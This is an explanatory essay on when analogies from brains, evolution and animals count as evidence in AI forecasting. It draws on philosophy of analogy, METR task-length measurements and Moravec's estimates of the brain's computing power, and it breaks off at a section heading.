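# Reasoning by analogy across levels of analysis in AI forecasting

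## What is an analogy across levels of analysis?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters make claims about systems that nobody has built yet, so they often reason by analogy from things people know better, such as the human brain, evolution or animal behaviour. An analogy runs across levels of analysis when the known fact concerns one scale or kind of description (neurons, say) and the forecast concerns another (a programmer's job). People argued this way before computers existed, and one of the best-known failures appeared in a newspaper.

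On 9 October 1903 the New York Times published an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Two days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac straight after launch. The editorial's writer compared engineers with nature, supposing that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become fit for easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years" (reprinted in the Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, 2019). Wilbur and Orville Wright flew on 17 December, 69 days after the editorial appeared.

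In this argument the evolution of birds is the *source*, the better-known thing we reason from, and the time engineers would need is the *target*, the thing we draw a conclusion about. An assumed link turns a fact about the source into a claim about the target. The 1903 forecast depended mostly on this link, which was an odd one, because both ends of the range for engineers are a thousand times the figure for the bird. The writer's reasons were that nature corrects errors of design better than people do, and that a bird keeps trying to fly while a machine is passive matter. Nobody had measured the factor of a thousand, and the figures for the birds were guesses too.

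The writer had noticed a *disanalogy*, a known difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and had counted it against the machine. But a larger disanalogy favored the machine, because an engineer can test a wing, see what is wrong with it and build a better one within weeks, whereas natural selection improves wings only over generations.

The Wrights' glider flights were better evidence available at the time than the history of birds. They made more than 700 of them in 1902, and the results led straight to their powered machine. These flights were *direct evidence*, which consists of observations of the quantity being forecast, made on the target itself or on close predecessors. The history of birds was *distant evidence*, which comes from another kind of system or another level and bears on the target only through an assumed link. Direct evidence can also mislead.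 Langley's crash was direct evidence, but anyone who judged the prospects of flight from that one machine would have been wrong.

### Two meanings of "level"

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system needs three descriptions. His first example, as Mazviita Chirimuuta (2022) recounts in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds because a shop needs totals. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers (in Arabic or Roman numerals, for instance) and the steps it follows to add them. The implementation level covers the cogs or circuits that carry out those steps. Marr thought the three levels were only "loosely related". Many procedures compute the same sum and many materials can run the same procedure, so a discovery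 at one level does not settle what an investigator will find at the next. He compared studying vision through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

Flight shows that two systems can match at one level and differ at another. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place aerodynamics at the computational level and the flapping and soaring of different species at the algorithmic level. An aeroplane obeys the same aerodynamics as a bird but has no feathers and doesn't flap. The 1903 writer's claim was at none of these levels, because it was about how long design takes, and we can infer little about that from a finished wing.

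"Level" can also mean scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) cites an influential list from 1958 that runs from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and multicellular living things to social groups. The things at each level are parts of the things at the next. Marr's levels are not related in this way, since an addition procedure is not a part of a cash register as a cog is. Even in biology the levels are untidy (blood contains water and vitamins directly, with no cells in between), and some philosophers doubt that the notion is useful at all. A comparable list for AI would run from single units in a network to a whole model, then to a firm that runs thousands of copies of it, and on to an economy. In debates about AI, "level of analysis" covers both the scale and the kind of description at which someone asks a question.

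Chirimuuta warns that the idea that one can explain a brain at a high level while ignoring the details below is itself an analogy, taken from machines that people designed in layers. Evolved organs may not divide into layers so neatly, which matters for any argument from brains.

### A change of level and a change of system

An inference can change level while staying within one system. Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Ku and colleagues summarise the work of researchers who used this fact about the computational level to predict that a model would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should not matter. The researchers then asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30,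 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which appears less often in writing. The prediction held, and it did not depend on a comparison with another kind of system.

Even this single step can fail. The essay *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes experiments on networks small enough to examine fully. The strongest signals were not always the ones that mattered most for the network's computation, so someone who relied on them could misjudge what the network was computing.

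An inference can also move from one system to another at the same level of analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine would also relieve pain, and he was right. Both the known fact and the conjecture concerned a drug's effect on a whole animal.

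Most analogies in AI forecasting change both the level of analysis and the system being studied. Someone who uses the signalling rate of neurons to predict the year when machines can do office work moves from cells to whole jobs, and from brains to computers. Each move needs its own link. If a forecaster gives each link a 70% chance of holding and treats the links as independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If either link fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the analogy no longer gives a reason to believe it.

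### How a network learns, and how forecasters count

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called *parameters*. Large models have billions of them. In *training*, a program repeatedly shows the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guess. *Running* the network means using it afterwards with the parameters fixed. Engineers know the hardware in detail and choose the training goal, but it is much harder to work out how the network uses the hardware to achieve that goal. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that automatic tuning on this scale obscures both the purpose of single parameters and the procedure behind a decision.

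Forecasters count computation in *FLOP*. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. As a rule of thumb, a standard network performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token when it runs, and about six when it trains, because training also involves computing how to change each parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, and about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on ten trillion tokens. The gap between these numbers causes confusion when people compare models with the brain. The brain's estimated computing power is a rate, so it corresponds to running a model rather than training it.

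*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP spent with that method count as 1.2 × 10²⁵.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the target to supply a base rate, which is how often something happened in those cases. The choice of class can decide the answer. The writer of 1903 grouped the flying machine with evolved organs. A reader who grouped it with machines that inventors had already made glide would have expected a much shorter wait.

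### One question, from direct to distant evidence

Suppose the question is when an AI system will do a month of software work unaided. The table below orders the evidence by its distance from that question.

| Evidence | What people observe | What a forecaster has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Real work | AI agents on jobs inside a company | Longer jobs, and other companies, will follow the same pattern |
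| Measured task lengths | AI agents on test tasks that have a known human working time | Test tasks resemble real projects, and the trend continues |
| Benchmark scores | AI models on puzzles or exam questions | A score converts into an ability to do long projects |
| Human learning | People acquiring the skill | Machines improve in the order, or at the pace, that people do |
| Animal brains | Nervous systems of different sizes | Brain size buys ability as network size does, and that ability extends to software |
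| Evolution | Species over very long periods | Engineers search for designs at some known multiple of evolution's speed |

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave AI systems the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR fits a curve of the form

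$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human working time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the formula gives one half. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the system can work alone for eight hours, a confusion that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) takes care to rule out. It may finish in minutes, or fail.

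Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best systems, such as OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would take six and a half doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours, which would happen early in 2029, within the five years the paper gave. METR (2026) estimated a faster pace since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports its main result, which is that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes a little over two doublings. If the week is a 50%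 horizon like METR's earlier figures, the trend reaches a month around the middle of 2027.

That date applies to a narrower question than the one at the start. A worker who fails half the time needs supervision, and the horizon at 80% success is considerably shorter, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out. The same paper notes that a computer could score every task in the original suite, and such tasks suit the way developers train these systems. METR's update included work that calls for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

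Records of real work give a lower starting point. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These figures put the 50% horizon inside OpenAI at around three hours, less than a tenth of METR's week. From there, even METR's fast doubling time would not give a one-month horizon until the middle of 2028. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it will take longer still, because the horizon has grown more slowly for real tasks than for test tasks. But OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents as the models improved. This weakens Naam's inference, because if the new tasks are harder,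 the success rates understate the progress. These estimates differ by one to a few years, which is small compared with the error of 1903.

Benchmark scores are a step further removed because they aren't measured in working time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard software, and 99.9% with software that managed the model's context in a way OpenAI had designed. Converting either score into weeks of programming requires a further assumption.

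An analogy with human learning compares AI to a different kind of system. The human pace looks like a poor guide to AI progress here. Programmers commonly need years to get from small repairs to month-long projects, while METR's horizon went from under two hours to about a week in less than two years, though those two measurements used different sets of tasks. Animal brains are a more distant comparison. No animal writes software, so the argument has to rely on some general ability that both brains and networks gain with size. Evolution provides only a duration, and the forecaster has to make up a rate for converting it into engineering time, as the Times did.

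This ranking would have looked different in 2010, when no AI system could do software work worth timing. Forecasters had to rely mostly on distant evidence for questions like this one, and they still do for questions about systems unlike any that exist today.

### Illustrating, suggesting and supporting

The same analogy can be harmless in one use and worthless in another. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 comparisons for AI, including a brain, an animal, an evolutionary process and a "blurry JPEG of the web". Many of these *illustrate*, meaning that they help a listener picture something but make no prediction. LawAI holds that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable. That seems right for illustrations, though even they can sway opinion. In a 2011 experiment that LawAI describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured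 law-and-order policies more than people who read about it as a "virus".

An analogy can also *suggest* a hypothesis, and it succeeds if the hypothesis is worth testing. Nineteenth-century physicists pictured atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way, but the false picture had led physicists to look for patterns in them.

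An analogy supports a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable, and how much more varies widely. Engineers can work out the stresses in a twisted structure from the flow of water through pipes. This inference is strong, even though water and steel are very different, because equations of the same form are known to govern both. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does. He claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable", and those similarities could support little more than that.

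Problems arise when a comparison offered as an illustration or a suggestion is later used as evidence. The flight of birds gave inventors good reason to think that something heavier than air could fly, but it gave the Times no basis for estimating how many years that would take. Schaumann kept the two uses separate. The curled tails of his mice suggested that meperidine would relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did.

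## What makes a similarity at another level count as evidence?

Schaumann guessed that meperidine would relieve pain because it was chemically similar to morphine and had the same odd effect on mice. Thomas Reid cited more similarities for his claim about life on other planets, but his argument was much weaker. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain the difference, and their answers apply equally to arguments from brains or animals to AI.

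### Why a long list is not enough

Counting similarities does not tell us how probable a further similarity is, as the entry on analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that if two things agree in nine of the ten properties we know about, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. But we have no fixed way of dividing the world into properties, so "turns on an axis" and "has day and night" could count as one similarity between Earth and Mars or as two. The person making the analogy also chooses which properties to list, and an advocate will find more similarities than a critic.

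Some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often live in groups, but these shared rules give us no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

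A brain and a neural network both have many simple units, connections of varying strength and a way of changing those strengths through experience. Listing more similarities like these would not by itself help anyone predict when an AI system will be able to run a company.

### Causes, relations and links

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set analogies out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Reid's argument looks like this in her format, with differences that astronomers established after his time:

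| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Orbits the sun, turns on an axis, has a moon | Orbits the sun, turns on an axis, has moons |
| Differing | Thick air, oceans | Thin air, no oceans |
| Unknown in the target | Has life | ? |

The rows show how alike the planets are, and each column shows how the properties of one planet depend on each other. Hesse thought an analogy needs causal relations within the columns. Reid had no reason to believe that moons cause life, so the shared moons did not support his conclusion. Hesse also required some observable similarities, and she rejected an analogy if a known difference affected the causally relevant properties.

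The causal condition is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

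Bad arguments can also meet the condition. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton recalls that scientists once thought heat was a fluid because it flows from hotter places to colder ones. They had a causal explanation for this, and they concluded that the total quantity of heat, like that of a fluid, stays the same. James Joule and others later showed that heat can turn into work. Hesse's rule about differences would exclude this analogy only after someone had discovered the difference.

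The psychologist Dedre Gentner judges an analogy more by whether the relations between the parts match than by which properties the two things share. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate this with two sentences, "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky". Fluffy appears in both, but people match her with Squeaky because both are chased, and Fido with Fluffy because both chase. If they then hear that Fluffy hid from Fido, they infer that Squeaky may have hidden too.

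Gentner and Forbus describe a program that reproduces this process, using an analogy between heat and water. The program is given the fact that water flows from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. It is also given the facts that the beaker is wider than the vial, that a cup of coffee is hotter than an ice cube, and that heat flows from the coffee to the ice. It first pairs every relation with every relation of the same kind, so "hotter than" is paired with both "higher pressure than" and "wider than". It then groups the pairs that are consistent with each other and scores the groups. The match with pressure scores higher than the match with width because a causal relation links pressure to the flow. Finally, the program copies that causal relation to the heat example, producing the hypothesis that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

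Gentner calls the preference for such connected sets of relations *systematicity*. It describes well how people interpret analogies, but a systematic analogy can still be poor evidence. For example, biologists have found microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggests that Mars might have life. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life. Gentner and Forbus treat the results of a mapping as "candidate inferences" that people have to test.

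The philosopher Paul Bartha (2010) first requires the arguer to state exactly what link holds within the source. The link may be a cause, a proof, a function or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies. The arguer must then show that the same kind of link could hold in the target and that no known difference prevents it.

Bartha's conditions are easiest to see at work in geometry. Among all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so we might guess that among all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. One proof for rectangles uses the fact that the geometric mean of two positive numbers is never greater than their ordinary average. The question is then whether this fact has a counterpart for boxes, and it does, because the same rule holds for three numbers. Applied to the areas of a box's three different faces, it gives

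$$V^{2/3} \le \frac{S}{6}$$

where $V$ is the volume and $S$ the surface area, with equality only for the cube. The many visible differences between a flat figure and a solid one do not matter, because the proof never used them.

The New York Times editorial of 1903 fails the same examination, because engineers can redesign a wing far faster than natural selection can.

An analogy that meets Bartha's conditions may still give a forecaster less than she needs. The conditions are mainly meant to show that a hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate, and a hypothesis can be worth investigating whether its probability is 5% or 60%. Asking only for the absence of known obstacles is also a problem, because the less we know about a target, the fewer obstacles we know of, and nobody knows much about AI systems that do not exist yet.

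### A general rule or a local fact

Norton doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad ones. Each time philosophers add a condition to such a rule, he argues, they find new cases that it handles badly, and at decisive points they still rely on intuition. He thinks each analogical inference draws its justification from a particular fact about the two systems, which people have to investigate for themselves.

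His best example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw through his telescope points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit area, as mountain tops do on Earth at dawn. The inference works because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way in both places. Galileo could use this fact to calculate a height of about four miles for the tallest lunar mountain. A head turning in a lamp-lit room would have served him as well as the Earth did, since the lamp lights the tip of the nose before the rest of it.

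Engineers treat some analogies in just this way. When a hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, it loses momentum through friction and it also loses heat. Osborne Reynolds proposed in the nineteenth century that the two losses happen by the same mechanism. In modern notation his analogy is

$$\frac{f}{8} = St$$

where $f$ measures friction and $St$, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Friction is easier to measure, so the equation would save engineers a lot of work. They tested it, and it fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids but is roughly right for turbulent gases. No theory of analogy could have told them that.

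Bartha (2020) grants that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema. The remaining dispute is whether general guidelines are worth having. Norton advises looking for the fact that the two cases share, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this advice does not help us judge an argument while it is unclear what that fact would be, as it was for Reid. AI forecasters usually face the same problem. They do not know whether a brain and a future machine share the relevant fact, but Bartha's two conditions at least help them say what that fact would have to be.

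### The extrapolator's circle

The same difficulty arises whenever researchers study one population to learn about another. The philosopher Daniel Steel called it the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. For example, we use rats to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in people because we cannot experiment on people. But to know whether the results in rats apply to people, we seem to need to know already how the chemical works in people, and if we knew that, we would not need to study rats.

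*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) puts the circle in symbols. Suppose X causes Y in the source through an intermediate step Z (X → Z → Y). To check that the same mechanism operates in the target, we would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But that would already tell us that X causes Y in the target, so we would no longer need the source.

Steel's solution, which he called *comparative process tracing*, is to compare mechanisms only at the stages where the source and target are likely to differ in ways that matter. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the source, then look in the target for a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If a difference at an earlier stage would have to show up there, and the late stage matches, they don't need to check the earlier ones.

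Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, so it was unclear whether humans were more like rats or mice. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott retells how researchers settled this without giving aflatoxin to people. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases, and the first is much the same in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats the product then binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells grown in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans.

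Human cells also had more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in people. Trott cautions that the setting might explain part of the difference, because the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

Steel's method works less well for forecasts. Khosrowi points out that in the aflatoxin case both the exposure and the cancers had already happened, and researchers only had to decide whether the exposure had caused the cancers. Someone predicting the effect of a new policy has no late stage to compare, because neither the policy nor its effects exist yet in the target. Khosrowi argues that the statistical data economists prefer cannot fill this gap, and suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence.

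Most AI forecasts are of this predictive kind. Researchers have one advantage over toxicologists because they can train small networks and interfere with them at any stage. They can therefore check whether a mechanism known from brains also operates in existing machines, but not whether later machines will keep it.

The thing whose effect we are predicting can also change the target. Steel takes a case from the anthropologist James Scott, who described an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. Then landowners, who now had to harvest quickly, rented combine harvesters instead of hiring poorer neighbours. Wages fell, and the rich no longer needed the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure labour. The early results misled people about what came later, even though they were direct evidence from the same village.

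### If the same function can run on different hardware

Some philosophers have argued that facts about the brain's hardware could not tell us much about AI even in principle. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam objected to the idea that pain is a particular state of the human brain. An octopus can presumably feel pain too, and its nervous system is very unlike ours. Jerry Fodor generalised the point in 1974. Money can consist of coins, paper or entries in a ledger, so we should not expect to turn the laws of economics into laws about metal or paper. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*, and as an argument about evidence it has four steps:

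1. What makes something a memory or an addition is the job it does in a system, whatever material does that job.
2. Very different materials can do the same job.
3. Systems with the same function therefore need not have any physical property in common that explains it.
4. So facts about the hardware of one system tell us little about what a system with other hardware can do.

The argument supports the claim that a computer could do whatever a brain does, but it also weakens any inference from a detail of the brain to a requirement or limit for machines.

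Step 1 depends on how coarsely we describe the job. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* observes that a cash register, a calculator and part of a brain can all add, but they match only because "adding" leaves out so much about each. The paper reports the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that living cells do a great deal of small-scale information processing that may matter to thought in its own right. For example, glial cells now seem to do more than keep neurons supplied, which biologists long believed was their only role. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a machine could do the job as coarsely described and still lack part of what the brain does.

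Researchers disagree about whether a brain has a separable layer of function at all. Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that it must, comparing evolution to a watchmaker. A watchmaker who builds stable sub-units and then joins them will finish far more watches than one who assembles every piece in a single run, and Simon thought evolution could only produce complex organisms in the same way. William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich replied in 2021 that evolution is more like tinkering, which reuses old parts for new purposes and produces a tangle of connections across levels.

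Step 4 goes too far even if the earlier steps are right. Different hardware can do the same job, but not necessarily at the same speed or cost. A computer made of wooden gears could in principle run a language model, but it would take longer than a human lifetime to produce the first word. Forecasts about when machines will do something are largely forecasts about cost, and cost depends on hardware. Multiple realisability is therefore more useful for answering the claim that machines can never do something than for estimating what it will take.

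Evolution offers a partial test of how freely function and hardware vary. Unrelated animals that faced the same task often evolved similar solutions, which we wouldn't expect if the task placed few limits on the design. Biologists call this *convergent evolution*. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both have eyes in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had no such eye. The wiring is different, because the nerve fibres in vertebrate eyes run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a blind spot, while in octopus eyes they run behind the cells and there is no blind spot. Insects see with compound eyes, so a single lens and retina isn't the only design that works.

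The physics of light seems to have narrowed the choice of optics but left the wiring fairly open. This suggests that what we learn from one system is more likely to hold for another if the task requires it. It also means that Putnam and Fodor were right about many details of the hardware but less right about overall design.

Convergence among animals can still mislead us about machines. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flapped their wings. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, so these four cases did not show that powered flight requires it. All four lineages had to grow their wings from living tissue and move them with muscles, but engineers have neither restriction. A forecaster should check whether several species are alike only because of some limit that does not apply to computers before she counts them as separate pieces of evidence about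 AI.

### How far should an analogy move a forecast?

None of these accounts gives a number. For that we need the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the observation, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose we want to know whether a food additive causes cancer in people, and we find that it causes cancer in rats. Assume, for illustration, that the probability of this result is 0.8 if the additive causes cancer in people and 0.3 if it doesn't, since rats sometimes react to things that do us no harm. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.7, so the result multiplies the odds that the additive causes cancer in people by 2.7. Someone who began at 50% should now be at about 73%, while someone who began at 10% should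 be at only about 23%.

The second probability, 0.3, matters as much as the first, and people who argue by analogy often leave it out. If harmless additives caused cancer in rats 60% of the time, the same result would raise a 50% probability only to 57%. If harmless additives caused cancer in rats 80% of the time, the result would not change the probability at all. An observation that is equally likely either way is not evidence, however closely the source resembles the target.

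Toxicologists can estimate both numbers from chemicals whose effects they know in rats and in people. Nobody has a comparable set of cases showing whether facts about brains or animals carry over to advanced AI, so forecasters have to guess both. Two careful people can disagree about the ratio by a factor of two or more. That is a reason to let most analogies change a forecast only modestly, and even less when the argument depends on several uncertain steps or when measurements of the AI systems themselves already answer the question.

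The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic worry. We normally change a probability when we learn something new, but the facts in an analogy are often old. Everyone who forecasts AI already knows that humans evolved. One solution is to let the analogy affect the starting probability, before any new evidence comes in. Another is to gather new evidence from the source. Physicists have built laboratory systems that obey the same equations as their models of black holes, and Radin Dardashti and colleagues argue that observations of these systems can confirm claims about real black holes. Their critics answer that nobody knows whether the equations describe real black holes, which is another instance of the extrapolator's circle.

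### Analogies that look like models

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who write about the dangers of AI rely on analogies far too much. He collected ten examples, including comparisons of AI to an alien species, an octopus that does not exist yet, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's apprentice. He wrote that such comparisons may be fine as illustrations, but that they lead listeners to believe someone has a specific and credible model of how AI will behave, when no such model exists.

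Barnett's main complaint was about how analogies are selected. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had passed on a comparison with people who raise a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and still tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that a kindly raised mind *could* turn out to be dangerous. But he thought that showing this is likely would require gathering all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and working out a base rate.

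Selection can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Take the illustrative probabilities from the rat example, and suppose that a writer can choose among ten animals whose outcomes are independent. If the hypothesis is false, each animal has a 0.3 chance of seeming to support it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the hypothesis is true, the chance is almost exactly 100%. The ratio drops from 2.7 to 1.03, and a reader who gave the hypothesis a 50% probability should raise it to only about 51%. This calculation applies only if the writer went looking for a suitable animal. A comparison that someone fixed in advance, for a stated reason, keeps its full ratio.

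One reply from Barnett's critics was that we should judge an analogy by the particular point it makes, not by how alike the two things are overall. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that a field is not made of string. The reply is correct and agrees with Bartha, who also asks only about differences that affect the conclusion. It answers people who reject an analogy because the source is strange, but it does not answer the complaint about selection, because an analogy to a retriever makes its point just as clearly as an analogy to a chimpanzee.

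Other critics said we should not discard evidence just because it is weak. Evolution is one of the few processes known to have produced intelligence, and although it differs from machine learning, it would be surprising if we could learn nothing from it. Barnett had left room for this view. He accepted analogies as members of a reference class and called them weak until someone makes them rigorous, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

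One critic made the sharper reply that Barnett's alternative had the same fault. Barnett had described his expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and fill roles shaped for humans. The critic objected that this borrowed the reassuring picture of human children. Barnett answered that he had set the passage apart from the rest of his post and meant it to be evocative, and he added a note there saying it was not an argument. Another critic thought familiar comparisons could be more dangerous than strange ones, because people who compare future AI to today's language models may assume too readily that present patterns will last, while those who compare it to aliens at least admit that they do not know what it will do.

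Barnett is right that a vivid comparison can't replace a model, but it can still be a small piece of evidence, as his critics say. A single case can refute a universal claim, such as "any mind raised with kindness will be safe", but showing how often something happens takes many fairly chosen cases.

### Five tests

These questions can be put to any analogy that someone offers as evidence in a forecast.

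1. Is there a shared mechanism? The arguer should be able to state what produces the result in the source, and point to some observation that the same process operates in the target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.
2. Which known disanalogies affect the conclusion, and in which direction? Cold makes life on Mars less likely even though Antarctica is cold too, while the speed of engineering made flight come sooner than the history of birds suggested.
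3. How many independent sources are there? With the illustrative ratio of 2.7, two independent sources would move even odds to about 88%. Two sources that agree because they share an ancestor, or a limit that the target lacks, may be worth little more than one.
4. Could the analogy have pointed the other way? It helps if the arguer chose the source before knowing what it would show, and if equally suitable sources lead to the same conclusion.
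5. Does it give a bound or a point estimate? Birds proved that flight was possible for something heavier than air, and the rat cells suggested a minimum for the effect of aflatoxin in people. To get from a bound to a date or a quantity, a forecaster also needs to know how far the target lies from the bound, and the analogy rarely contains that information.

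## Can the computing power of the brain date the arrival of human-level AI?

The human brain is the only system we know of that can do everything people can do, so forecasters have long asked how much computing power it has and when machines will have as much. The full method has four steps:

1. Estimate how fast the brain processes information, in FLOP/s.
2. Work out how much computation it would take to train a machine of similar ability.
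3. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, and how far better algorithms will stretch it.
4. Find the year when what they can afford reaches what they need.

Only the first two steps rely on biology. The third depends on chip prices, budgets and software, which people can measure directly. The earliest forecasters went almost straight from the first step to the third.

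### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the sum. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image ten times a second, signalling edges and movement. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so to match the retina a computer would need

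$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴.

The figure for the retina came from working programs, but scaling it up to the whole brain was much less secure. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and reached 10¹³. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹². The same measurement of the retina therefore leads to totals a hundredfold apart, and each total assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per neuron or per cubic centimetre, as the retina does.

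Moravec offered chess as a check on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a rate equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

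Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, reports that in 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in 2023. Forecasters could tolerate gaps this large because computers were improving exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a 2,000-fold increase takes only eleven years.

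### Did Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010?

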